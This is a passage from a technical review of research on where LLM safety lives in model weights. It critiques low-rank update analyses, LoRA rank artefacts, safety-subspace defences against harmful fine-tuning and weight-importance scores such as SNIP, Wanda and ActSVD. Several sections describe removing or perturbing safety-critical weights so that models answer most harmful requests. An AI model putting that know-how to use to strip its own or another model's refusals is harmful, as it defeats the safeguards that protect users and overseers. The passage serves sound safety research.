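Cai and colleagues also claimed that the strongest direction changes almost linearly over the course of training, and they used this to predict the final update early. The update they predicted 40% of the way through a DAPO run gave an average score of 53.3% over six benchmarks, against 53.4% for the finished model. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, tested linearity more directly. They fitted straight lines to the first ten checkpoints of each run and predicted the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, the prediction was worse than guessing the average value. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of test, because Cai and colleagues' high linearity scores measure how well a line fits the checkpoints used to fit it. Predicting benchmark accuracy is also easier than predicting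 the weights, since many different weights can give the same accuracy.

### Rank that LoRA imposes

Chen and colleagues also compared full training with LoRA and found that the strongest direction was much more dominant under LoRA. They measured dominance as the largest singular value divided by the sum of all singular values. LoRA's rank limit explains part of the gap. A rank-16 update has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so this ratio can't be below 1/16, or 6.25%, while for an unrestricted 4,096-by-4,096 update it can be as low as 0.02%. This fixed lower limit doesn't explain all of the concentration, because the ratio also rose during LoRA training.

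Chen and colleagues wanted to make updates easier to predict, so a restricted rank is an advantage for them. But if someone trains a safety adapter with rank-16 LoRA, finds that the update uses no more than 16 directions, and reports that safety is low-rank, the argument is circular, because the training method guaranteed the result. The update's stable rank cannot exceed 16 either. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that is 0.4% of the maximum, compared with 25% for noise.

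A rank measurement on a LoRA update can still be informative if it falls well below the adapter's rank limit and stays there when the limit rises. If adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 all learn the same behaviour and all have a stable rank of about 3, the limit isn't keeping the value low. If the value rises each time the adapter rank is increased, it mostly reflects that setting. The safest comparison is with full fine-tuning on the same data.

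LoRA can also find a different solution from full training. Ye and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters with reinforcement learning and compared each one with the strongest direction of the full update. The cosine between the two was close to zero in nearly every layer. For two rank-1 matrices, this cosine is the product of the cosine between their output directions and the cosine between their input directions, so a poor match in either pair is enough to bring it close to zero. The output directions matched better than the input directions. Even so, the success of a rank-1 adapter is weak evidence about which direction full training relies on.

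### Shrinking everything equally

The size of the change also mattered in Altaf's test of Timber, an editing method Wu and colleagues designed to improve instruct models without further training. Timber computes the entropy effective rank of each update matrix, keeps that many of the strongest directions and multiplies the rest by a factor below 1 (0.2 is recommended). On Qwen3-0.6B, the effective rank is so high that Timber leaves 83% of the directions unchanged. These hold 98.9% of the energy, so the edit affects only the remaining 1.1%. Rounding in bf16 adds a 16% error to this tiny change.

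Altaf compared it with an edit that uses the stable rank as the cutoff. This leaves 41.4% of the energy at full strength and halves the remaining directions, which reduces the size of the update to

√(0.414 + 0.5² × 0.586) ≈ 0.75

of the original. The control was to multiply the whole update by about 0.75, giving the same size without choosing any directions. All the edits ran on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, with eight sampled answers per problem.

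| Edit to the Qwen3-0.6B update | Samples correct | Problems with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Timber, weak directions × 0.2 | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Timber, weak directions × 0.5 | 63.1% | 85.9% |
| Stable-rank cutoff, weak directions × 0.5 | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 65.8% | 87.8% |

Shrinking everything equally raised the share of correct samples by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 4.5, and beat both cutoffs. Neither version of Timber had a detectable effect. An equal reduction in size did at least as well as the stable-rank edit, so that edit's gain in the last column is not evidence that its choice of directions helped.

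The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 25.9% to 22.9% with even shrinkage, though the interval just includes no change. It fell to 21.3% with a stronger version of the stable-rank edit. The chance that at least one of four answers was right rose from 46.6% to 54.0% with even shrinkage, but Altaf made about thirty comparisons, and about one would be expected to stand out by chance. Timber's recommended setting raised accuracy by 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.0. Wu and colleagues reported a gain of 5.1 points for the same model on the same questions. Altaf used different prompts and shorter answers, and under those settings a gain of up to three points is plausible but a gain of five is unlikely.

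The experiment covers one small model, so it doesn't show that shrinking an update generally helps. It is useful as a control, because a spectral cutoff has to do better than an equal reduction in size before anyone can credit the choice of directions. Neither cutoff clearly did better on these two benchmarks.

Altaf also deleted the weaker directions entirely and tested the model on 300 of the GSM8K problems. With the stable-rank cutoff, this removed 59% of the energy and lowered the share of correct samples from 63.4% to 59.3%. Mathematics may be a poor test of how much of this update survived, because the base model, with a prompt suited to it, solved 59.5% of the full test set without any update.

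### Are the strongest directions specific to safety?

An edit might show that certain directions matter without showing that they matter for safety in particular. Ponkshe and colleagues used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to test whether the strongest directions are specific to safety. They took the strongest output directions of the alignment update and, separately, of their safety-only update. They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, projected each new update onto the chosen directions, and tested the result. They measured usefulness by mathematics accuracy and had another language model rate answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

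The experiment had two controls. One picked the same number of directions at random from the alignment update's own singular directions, and the other took them from a random matrix. The subspace of strongest directions and the two control subspaces all kept about the same share of the new update's energy, and that share grew in proportion to the number of directions. Differences in behaviour therefore cannot come from differences in size. This is an advantage over the tests that enlarge one direction.

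The part of an update in the strongest alignment directions generally had more effect than a part of equal energy in random directions. It improved mathematics more after mathematics training and made answers more harmful after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, whatever the training data. The advantage over random directions was often small. With 75% of the directions kept after harmful training, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 3.66, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for the two controls. The smallest Qwen model scored 1.90, between its controls at 1.92 and 1.83.

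They repeated the test on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. The table gives the mathematics accuracy and harm score of three Qwen2.5 models when the projection used half the directions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Strongest half | Random half of the update's directions | Directions from a random matrix | Whole new update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 55%, 1.80 | 53%, 1.63 | 52%, 1.68 | 60%, 2.16 |
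| 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.62 | 64%, 1.57 | 73%, 1.99 |
| 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.60 | 76%, 1.46 | 75%, 1.48 | 81%, 1.96 |

The text accompanying these figures describes removing the directions, but the caption and the steady rise towards the fully fine-tuned model suggest that they were kept. If so, keeping the strongest half made every model more harmful than keeping either random half did. In mathematics, the strongest half had an advantage of two or three points in the smallest model, one point in the middle one and none in the largest. The directions might therefore matter slightly more for harmful behaviour, rather than strengthening useful and harmful learning alike as claimed, although differences of about 0.1 on a five-point scale could easily be noise.

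Removing the strongest directions did not help either. Ponkshe and colleagues report that harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, while mathematics performance dropped more. If the harmful part of the update were concentrated in the strongest directions, removing them should have reduced harm faster. They found the same pattern when they edited single layers and when they used a model whose only safety training was DPO.

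The design has a gap because all the chosen directions came from alignment or safety training. The strongest directions in updates from ordinary text might amplify later learning just as well. This is plausible because Altaf found that instruction tuning and Wikipedia training produce similarly shaped updates. Repeating the projections with an update from Wikipedia training would test it.

### Measuring overlap between updates

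Ponkshe and colleagues went on to ask whether safety might lie in some other set of directions, by comparing the updates with one another. For each update, they took the smallest set of output directions that holds a chosen share of the energy. If Q_A and Q_B are the matrices whose columns are those directions for updates A and B, and there are k_A and k_B of them, the overlap is

energy of (Q_Aᵀ Q_B) / min(k_A, k_B).

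It is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one and 0 if the two are at right angles. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space also overlap. Each direction in B has, on average, k_A/d of its squared length inside A, so the k_B directions together contribute k_A k_B/d. Dividing by the smaller of the two counts leaves

chance overlap = max(k_A, k_B) / d.

In a space of 4,000 dimensions, subspaces of 400 and 1,000 directions overlap by 25% by chance. Capturing 90% of an update's energy can take half of all its directions, which raises the chance overlap in a square matrix to about 50%. An overlap is therefore as hard to interpret without its chance level as a rank is without its noise baseline. Using small fixed subspaces avoids much of this problem. In Altaf's comparisons with 16 directions, the chance overlap was only 2% to 4%.

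All pairs of updates overlapped more than they would by chance, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped the most. With models tuned only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the mathematics and safety updates. If there were a common safety subspace, one might instead expect the alignment and harmful updates to overlap the most, since one adds safety and the other removes it.

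The first of these results may be due to the updates' starting points. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned model, while the alignment update started from the base model, and a shared starting point could make two updates more alike regardless of what they train the model to do. This does not explain the result for the safety-tuned models, where the mathematics and harmful updates again shared a starting point but were not the closest pair. That result is therefore the stronger evidence against a subspace devoted to safety.

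Overlap also cannot distinguish learning to refuse from learning to comply, because it is the same for an update and its exact reverse. It can also miss a clear separation between two sets of activations. If the activations for harmful prompts all lie near one end of a line through the origin and those for harmless prompts lie near the other end, their subspaces are the same and their overlap is 1, although a single threshold would separate them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations from harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with those from mathematics prompts than with those from another harmful set. This shows that the prompts share their main directions, but it is weaker evidence that no direction separates them.

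### Defences built on a safety subspace

Several defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that the strongest directions *are* specific to safety, and their reported results are good. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) restore a model's safety after fine-tuning has weakened it. They train a copy of the aligned model on 500 harmful answers and subtract the copy's weights from the original's, which gives a "safety vector" pointing from unsafe to safe. To find the safety subspace, they run 128 harmful requests and the model's refusals through the aligned model and take the strongest directions of each layer's outputs. This step is based on Wei and colleagues' ActSVD. They then add to the fine-tuned model only the part of the safety vector that lies in this subspace.

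In one test, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct refused 4% of a set of harmful requests after training on news classification. The repair raised this to 100%, while classification accuracy fell from 86% to 85%. RESTA, an earlier method that adds the whole safety vector, raised refusals to 51% and lowered accuracy to 69%. On a medical question-answering task, both methods restored refusals to above 90%, but RESTA reduced the quality of the answers far more.

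These comparisons do not control for size. The whole safety vector is larger than its projection, so RESTA may have done more damage partly because it made a bigger change. Shrinking the whole vector to the size of the projected one would test that, and using a random subspace of the same rank would test whether the chosen directions matter. Zhou and colleagues' main comparisons include neither test. Their method can also enlarge the strongest directions. In an ablation, refusals approached the aligned model's level once the weight on those directions exceeded 2.5. The projection applies the weight twice, so a weight of 2.5 multiplies the strongest direction by 6.25. This raises the same question as the enlarged direction in the reinforcement learning tests.

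Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, instead edit the new update. They take the input and output directions that hold 95% of the energy of the alignment update and divide a LoRA update into four blocks, according to whether each side lies inside or outside those subspaces. The block that is inside on both sides stays as it is. Each of the other three shrinks by the factor

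1 / (1 + E / E_ref),

where E is the energy of the block and E_ref is the energy of the protected block plus 5% of the total.

The test used adapters trained on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones. The table gives accuracy at following instructions and the share of harmful requests that succeeded. SafeLoRA is an earlier method that projects the adapter onto alignment directions.

| Model after the edit | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy, harmful successes | Gemma-3-4B: accuracy, harmful successes |
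|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.6%, 2.7% | 76.5%, 2.5% |
| LoRA, no correction | 83.0%, 60.6% | 84.4%, 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9%, 62.1% | 85.1%, 4.0% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2%, 1.7% | 85.8%, 1.4% |

These are large improvements in safety, and on Gemma they came at no cost in accuracy. But the method shrinks any update with energy outside the protected block, whether or not the alignment directions have anything to do with safety. Suppose that each subspace covers half of its space and that the adapter's energy is evenly spread, with a quarter in each block. E_ref is then 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 of the total, so the three unprotected blocks shrink to 0.55 of their size and the whole adapter to

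√(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55²) ≈ 0.69.

An adapter that learned harmful behaviour from 5% of its data might lose much of that behaviour from such a reduction alone, while keeping most of what it learned from the other 95%. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' comparison with other defences does not include an adapter shrunk equally in all directions. SafeLoRA failed on Llama and succeeded on Gemma, which also shows that using alignment directions is not enough for a reliable defence, though SafeLoRA's results depend on a threshold for choosing which layers to project.

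The projections by Ponkshe and colleagues show why this control is important. In all three Qwen models, keeping only the part of the mixed update in the strongest half of the alignment directions gave a safer model than the whole update did. Keeping a random half of the directions gave even safer models. Without this second comparison, the projection onto the strongest directions would look like a successful defence.

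## Scoring which weights safety depends on

Importance scores need only the aligned model, whereas truncation and projection start from ΔW and so also need a base model. Wei and colleagues used three such scores, SNIP, Wanda and ActSVD, to estimate that safety depends on about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the ranks. SNIP and Wanda came from research on pruning, which shrinks networks by setting weights to zero, and Wei and colleagues developed ActSVD themselves.

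### SNIP

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to know which connections in a network matter for a task. The direct way is to delete each weight in turn and measure the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), but a network with millions of weights would need millions of test runs. Instead, they multiplied every weight w by a switch c, which is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is gone, and calculated how fast the loss L changes as c moves away from 1. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out the result, which follows from the chain rule:

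∂L/∂c = w × ∂L/∂w

Moving the switch from 1 to 0 should therefore change the loss by about −w × ∂L/∂w. The SNIP score is the absolute value of that number. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the weights.

This is a first-order estimate, so it assumes the slope of the loss stays constant as the weight goes to zero. It can be badly wrong when the loss curves. If the loss is (w − 1)² and the trained weight is 1, the slope is zero and so is the score, but deleting the weight would raise the loss from 0 to 1.

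Lee and colleagues designed the score for untrained networks. They dropped the sign because a connection with a strong effect in either direction was worth keeping for training to adjust. That reasoning doesn't apply to a trained model, where it matters whether a weight promotes or hinders refusals.

To score weights for safety, Wei and colleagues use a loss that is low when the model assigns high probability to a given refusal. They score each weight on each example separately, take the absolute values and then average them. A weight with a signed score of 1 on one refusal and −1 on another therefore gets an average of 1, whereas averaging first would give 0.

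### Wanda

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score a weight by its effect on the output of its own layer:

Wanda score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the weight's input over all tokens. The motivating example is an output with two inputs. Pruning by size alone would delete the smaller weight, but if that weight's input is much larger than the other's, deleting it changes the output more than deleting the larger weight would. This matters in language models because a few internal features can be about 100 times larger than typical ones.

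The score is exact for a single weight. Deleting w changes the output by w × x at each token, and the size of that change over all tokens is |w| × ‖x‖. When several weights are deleted, their scores leave out interactions. If weights of 1 and −1 receive identical inputs, their contributions cancel, so deleting both changes nothing, however high each one scores. Sun and colleagues show that Wanda is a simplified form of an older kind of pruning score that accounts for how inputs vary together.

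Wanda compares each weight only with the others in its row, which all feed the same output, and prunes the same share of every row. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better for language models than comparing weights across a whole layer, though not for image classifiers. Wei and colleagues also compare weights within rows, for both Wanda and SNIP. Their list of top-scoring weights therefore contains the same share of every row in every layer, so it cannot show that safety is concentrated in particular layers.

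The pruning results are good evidence that low-scoring weights are dispensable. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.7% to 56.2% with Wanda, and to 51.1% when they removed the smallest weights. Safety research uses the highest-scoring weights, where each deletion changes the model more and the pruning results are much weaker evidence that the scores are accurate.

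### One row, two rankings

SNIP and Wanda can rank the same weights in opposite orders. Suppose two weights, A and B, both equal 1 and feed the same output, and the data consist of two tokens. The loss signal at each token is how fast the loss rises as the output rises.

```
                  token 1    token 2
input to A           3          3
input to B           1         -1
loss signal         0.5       -0.5
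```

The loss gradient for a weight is the sum, over tokens, of its input times the loss signal.

| | SNIP | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 3 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.5) = 0 | √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 |
| Weight B | 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1 | √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 |

Wanda ranks A first because A has a larger effect on the output. SNIP ranks B first because A's effects on the loss at the two tokens cancel, while B's add up.

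SNIP's unsigned score also ignores whether deleting a weight raises or lowers the loss. Deleting B lowers the output by 1 at the first token and raises it by 1 at the second, and each change lowers the loss by about 0.5. If the tokens belong to a refusal, deleting B makes the refusal *more* likely, but SNIP would still list B among the weights that matter most for safety. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a signed score to find weights that support a behaviour and leave out those that suppress it.

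With only one token, SNIP and Wanda rank the weights within a row in the same order. The gradient is then a single product, so the SNIP score is |w| × |x| × |loss signal| and the Wanda score is |w| × |x|. The loss signal is the same for every weight in the row, so it cannot change their order unless it is zero, in which case every SNIP score in the row is zero. Any disagreement within a row must therefore come from how the methods combine tokens or which tokens they include. Wei and colleagues calculate Wanda scores only on the answer tokens, but the SNIP gradient also includes contributions from the prompt tokens, because the answer depends on them through attention.

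### ActSVD

ActSVD scores the output directions of a layer instead of its individual weights. Let X hold the inputs that a layer receives while the model writes refusals, with one column per token, so that WX holds the layer's outputs. The goal is to find the matrix Ŵ of rank k that changes those outputs least, as measured by the energy of WX − ŴX. The solution is to decompose WX into singular values and directions, collect its k strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U, and set

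Ŵ = U Uᵀ W.

This works because U Uᵀ W X is the truncation of WX to its k strongest directions, and no matrix of rank k is closer to WX. Wei and colleagues call the individual pieces "ranks" of the weight matrix, but their directions are the singular directions of WX, not of W. For example, if W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, both of its singular values are 1, so no direction is stronger than another in W alone. With the inputs of weights A and B above, the outputs equal the inputs and have energies of 18 and 2, so the first output is the strongest direction and holds 90% of the energy. Weighting by activations can change the apparent rank of an update in the same way.

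| Score | What it scores | What it estimates | Uses the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | One weight | Change in the loss on a refusal if the weight is zero | Yes |
| Wanda | One weight | Change in the layer's output if the weight is zero | No |
| ActSVD | One output direction | Energy of the layer's output along that direction | No |

ActSVD does not use the loss, so it can rank a direction high just because the layer's outputs are large along it. The outputs may be equally large along that direction when the model writes something unrelated to safety, such as a recipe.

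### What the model uses and what alignment changed

Because all three scores use W and not ΔW, a high score does not mean that alignment changed the weight. Take two weights with the same loss gradient of 2:

| Weight before alignment | Weight after alignment | SNIP score | Estimated effect of undoing the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

SNIP gives the weight that alignment barely changed a score twenty times higher than the other weight's. The last column uses the same first-order estimate but replaces the weight with its change, ΔW, which reverses the order. To find which changes matter, one could calculate ΔW times the gradient for every weight, which would require the base model.

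Another way to study alignment's effect is to score weights in models from before and after alignment. Orgad and colleagues did this for the weights that models use to write harmful answers. They could remove these weights from aligned models with little damage to other abilities, but this was much harder in the corresponding base models. When they disabled refusal in the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, this separation between harmful generation and other abilities mostly disappeared in checkpoints from before preference training, but remained in those from the DPO stage onwards. Alignment therefore seems to change how a model relies on its weights, although extra training of any kind could contribute. The comparison does not show which weights alignment changed.

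### Separating safety from utility

To refuse a request, a model has to understand it and write a grammatical reply. The weights that score highest on refusals therefore include many that the model needs for other tasks. When Wei and colleagues removed the top SNIP or Wanda weights from Llama2-7B-chat, the model lost its safety completely, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 58% to about 35%. Removing just the top ActSVD direction, out of 4,096, lowered accuracy to 38%. Three of the tasks offer two choices and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. Because these models lost general ability as well as safety training, their failure to refuse is weak evidence about safety.

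For individual weights, they use a set difference. They score every weight for safety on refusals and for utility on ordinary instructions, then select the weights that rank near the top for safety but not for utility. For example, if weights 1, 2 and 3 in a row of ten score highest for safety, and weights 2, 3 and 7 score highest for utility, only weight 1 is selected. If the utility list were long enough to include weight 1, none would be selected, so the number of selected weights depends on both cutoffs. A weight that ranks high for safety and falls just below the utility cutoff is still selected, even though ordinary tasks may need it nearly as much as the weights just above the cutoff.

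For directions, they use orthogonal projection. If P_s projects onto the strongest output directions for refusals and P_u onto the strongest for ordinary text, the part of the matrix they remove is

(I − P_u) P_s W.

P_s W is the part that writes to the safety directions, and I − P_u takes out whatever lies along the utility directions. For example, let W be the identity, with (1, 0) as the safety direction and (1, 1) as the utility direction:

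```
     W          removed part      edited matrix
| 1  0 |       |  0.5  0 |        | 0.5  0 |
| 0  1 |       | -0.5  0 |        | 0.5  1 |
```

Before the edit, the input (1, 0) produced (1, 0). It now produces (0.5, 0.5), the part of the old output that lies along the utility direction. For any input, the edit leaves the output along the utility directions unchanged, because P_u (I − P_u) is zero. But this is guaranteed only within one layer and only for the listed utility directions. The rest of the output can change, and ordinary tasks may use it too.

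Neither method is guaranteed to separate the two behaviours. When Orgad and colleagues tried their version of the set difference on factual knowledge, general performance fell in proportion to what they removed. Finding a region whose removal damages safety much more than utility is therefore informative.

### Where the 3% comes from

Wei and colleagues studied Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat because both had extensive safety training. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, using 420 to calculate scores and 100 for testing. The 7B model supplied the refusals. Results were similar whether the data included each full refusal or only its opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". The utility data were instructions and answers from Alpaca-Cleaned, with safety-related examples removed.

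They measured utility with the six multiple-choice tasks and safety by the share of harmful requests that succeeded. A request counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. They tested safety in ordinary use and under two kinds of attack, one that changes how the model samples words and one that adds an optimised string to the request.

They then tried a wide range of cutoffs for the safety and utility lists and measured both outcomes for each combination. The main comparison includes only edits that removed less than 3% of the weights, and the best combinations all kept accuracy above 50%. The 3% figure is therefore close to a limit of the search rather than a finding from the scores, since any ranking has a top 3%.

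The following results are for the 7B model.

| Best combinations | Harmful requests that succeed, ordinary use | Same, under attack | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | about 0% | not comparable | 58% |
| Under 1% of weights removed | 6–21% | 84–97% | 54–58% |
| 1% to 3% of weights removed | 70–92% | 91–99% | 51–53% |
| Under 2.5% of directions removed | 65–71% | 88–100% | 57–59% |

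How many weights count as critical therefore depends on what counts as breaking safety. Less than 1% of the weights was enough to break safety under attack, but breaking it in ordinary use took more and reduced utility. Accuracy fell from 58% to between 51% and 53%. Since guessing would score 37.5%, the model had lost between a quarter and a third of its ability on these tasks. With a stricter utility limit, the search would have given a different percentage. Changing directions preserved utility better, and the 2.5% figure for directions is an upper bound, since some of the best combinations changed far fewer.

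The experiment supports the claim that removing a certain set of less than 3% of the weights makes these models answer most harmful requests while moderately reducing their utility. Safety depends on many more weights than this set contains, because the set difference deliberately leaves out weights that refusals share with ordinary tasks. Other sets, perhaps smaller ones, might also break safety just as well. For both reasons, the common summary that "3% of the weights are responsible for safety" is wrong.

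Wei and colleagues add to the confusion by calling a single weight a "neuron". Li and colleagues point out that other work on safety regions uses the word for a whole row or column of a matrix, which contains thousands of weights.

Another weakness is that the safety measure counts nonsense from a damaged model as a successful attack, because the nonsense contains no refusal phrases. Orgad and colleagues had this problem when testing their own edited models, so they relied instead on StrongREJECT, a classifier that also checks whether an answer gives specific, relevant information. The 50% accuracy level offers some protection against this error, but a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still write poor text.

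Wei and colleagues also compared the set difference with probing, which trains a simple classifier to read information from a model's activations. Probes on about half of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units of the attention component) distinguished harmful from harmless requests with more than 95% accuracy. Removing the most accurate heads damaged safety less than removing the set-difference weights did at the same level of utility, so a component can carry information about harmfulness without refusals depending on it.

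### Overlap in attention and MLP layers

Wei and colleagues measured how much safety and utility overlap in each matrix. For weights, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both the safety and utility lists divided by the number on either. For directions, they used the same subspace overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues later applied to updates. Safety and utility overlapped less in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices by both measures, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers encode more differentiated behaviours.

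Chance may explain a little of the difference in subspace overlap between the MLP and attention matrices. Two of the three MLP matrices in Llama2-7B have 11,008 outputs, compared with 4,096 for the attention matrices, so random subspaces of the same size would overlap less than half as much in them. This size difference does not affect the Jaccard index, because both lists take a fixed share of every row. The agreement between the two measures therefore suggests that chance is not the whole explanation.

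But large weights can inflate the index. Both the safety score and the utility score of a weight contain the factor |w|, so large weights tend to appear on both lists whatever the data. A matrix with a few very large weights would show a high overlap even between two unrelated behaviours. Comparing the utility list with a list from another ordinary task, such as translation, would show how much of the overlap is specific to safety.

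### Other scores find other weights

In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that SNIP assumes each weight will change in proportion to its size. That is true for deletion, where a weight of 1 changes by 1 and a weight of 0.01 by 0.01, but not for fine-tuning. Their score, ESI, multiplies the gradient by a standard deviation that estimates how much a weight is likely to vary. It also replaces the loss on fixed refusals with the probability that a judge model rates the model's own answers as safe.

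They tested the scores by adding random noise to the top-ranked weights. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the HarmBench dataset that succeeded when the noise affected 1% of the weights.

| Model | No noise | Random weights | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, aligned | 15.3 | 15.6 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B, aligned | 16.2 | 16.9 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
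| Qwen3-30B-A3B, aligned | 3.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |

SNIP and Wanda clearly beat random selection in the aligned models, so their rankings contain information about safety. In the base model they hardly beat it, perhaps because there was less refusal behaviour to disrupt. ESI's advantage is harder to interpret because ESI differs from SNIP in both the size factor and the objective, and this test cannot separate their effects. The test also used noise, whereas SNIP estimates the effect of deleting weights, and a score should do best on the kind of change it was designed for.

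The random baseline matches the number of weights but not their size, even though SNIP and Wanda favour large weights. Orgad and colleagues used a stricter control for their own edits. They drew random weights of similar size from the same matrices, and this control did not reproduce their effect.

ESI also locates safety-critical weights differently. In ordinary models, Qi and colleagues found many of them in the value matrices and MLPs of the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, the critical weights were mostly in the MLPs of the late layers. A method that selects an equal share of the weights in every row could not have revealed this pattern from its rankings alone.

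The size of the region varies even more than its location. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues compared the refusal region found by Wei and colleagues' method with one found by a signed score on different data. Removing either region had similar effects on behaviour, but the first contained about 2,600 times as many weights. They report an overlap of 0.02% and call it near zero. If that is a share of the smaller region, the two are almost completely separate. If it is a Jaccard index, which they use for other comparisons, the highest possible value for regions of such unequal size is about 0.04% (1/2,600), so about half of the smaller region would lie inside the larger one. In either case, most of the weights in the larger region were unnecessary for the effect, so its size is a poor estimate of how many weights refusal depends on.

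## Checking that a method finds the same region twice

Two scoring methods can select different weights because they measure different things. But if a single method finds the part of a model that safety depends on, it should find much the same part from one set of harmful requests as from another. Li and colleagues call this *convergent identifiability* and make it one of three tests for a safety region. Different datasets should lead to the same region, even if each covers a different kind of harm. The other two tests are *reliability*, which means that removing, rescaling or freezing the region changes how safely the model behaves, and *locality*, which means that the same change doesn't affect the model's other abilities.

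Earlier papers had tested reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergence. Even reliability can depend on the kind of change. The papers that introduced SafeNeuron and SafeLayer, two of the methods below, report that freezing the region protects a model during later fine-tuning, but Wei and colleagues found that freezing their region did not.

### Four methods, ten datasets

Li and colleagues tested four methods for convergence on models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. They count SNIP and Wanda, which score single weights, as one method. SafeNeuron scores whole rows or columns of a matrix by how much the model's internal representation changes without them, and keeps those that rank near the top for every request in the dataset. NLSR trains a LoRA adapter to make the model safer, reduces the adapter's rank and keeps the largest 20% of entries in each of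 its two matrices. SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive middle layers.

For each of the first three methods, they used the kind of data its inventors had used and drew nine new samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions. The samples held between 128 and 2,000 examples. They calculated the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. For two regions, this is the Jaccard index. They then removed the components that the same method selected on ordinary instructions and calculated the IoU again. Each cell of the table gives the IoU before and after this removal.

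| Method | Llama | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.29–0.42, then 0.17–0.24 | 0.30–0.42, then 0.20–0.26 | 0.35–0.46, then 0.21–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.57–0.72, then 0.27–0.35 | 0.56–0.69, then 0.28–0.37 | 0.57–0.69, then 0.26–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.62, then 0.16 | 0.57, then 0.17 | 0.48, then 0.14 |
| NLSR | 0.39, then 0.08 | 0.01, then 0.001 | 0.45, then 0.09 |

The Llama model is Llama-2-7B-chat, except for NLSR, which used Llama-3-8B. The ranges for SNIP and Wanda come from different cutoffs. On Llama-2-7B, for example, SNIP's IoU is 0.29 when it selects the top 1% of weights and 0.42 when it selects the top 9%.

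SafeLayer has two stages, and only the first gave consistent results. In all four models tested, the internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests began to diverge in the middle layers, at the same place for all ten datasets. The second stage finds the exact boundaries of this region by rescaling blocks of layers and counting how many harmless requests the model then refuses. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published counts, though they had to write their own test for refusals because the original code was unavailable. The upper boundary also varied with the dataset. In Llama 2, the count peaked when the block ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29.

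They conclude that these methods seem to find dataset-specific patterns, and that safety regions as currently defined are unlikely to be intrinsic to a model. They describe this as a diagnosis of the methods' consistency and don't dispute that the methods can work in particular settings.

The NLSR result may have a simpler explanation. A LoRA update is a product BA, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, swapping two columns of B and the matching two rows of A moves their entries but leaves the update unchanged. Two adapters could therefore make identical changes to the model but have their large entries in different positions. Comparing the products would avoid this problem.

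### What an overlap of 0.29 allows

With an IoU of 0.29, the stable share of each region could be as high as 80%, not just 29%. Li and colleagues do not calculate this upper limit, but it follows from the definition of IoU when the ten regions are equal in size, as they are for SNIP and Wanda before the utility weights are removed.

Suppose each region contains s weights, I weights are in all ten regions (the core), and U weights are in at least one. The IoU is I/U, and the core's share of each region is c = I/s. Since U is at least s, c is at least the IoU, which gives the lower bound of 29%. The exact minimum is 31%, because every weight outside the core is missing from at least one region, which makes U slightly larger than s.

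The core's share is largest when no weight outside the core appears in more than one region. Each region then adds s − I weights of its own, so U = I + 10(s − I). Dividing everything by s gives

```
0.29 = c / (c + 10(1 − c))
   c = 2.9 / 3.61 ≈ 0.80
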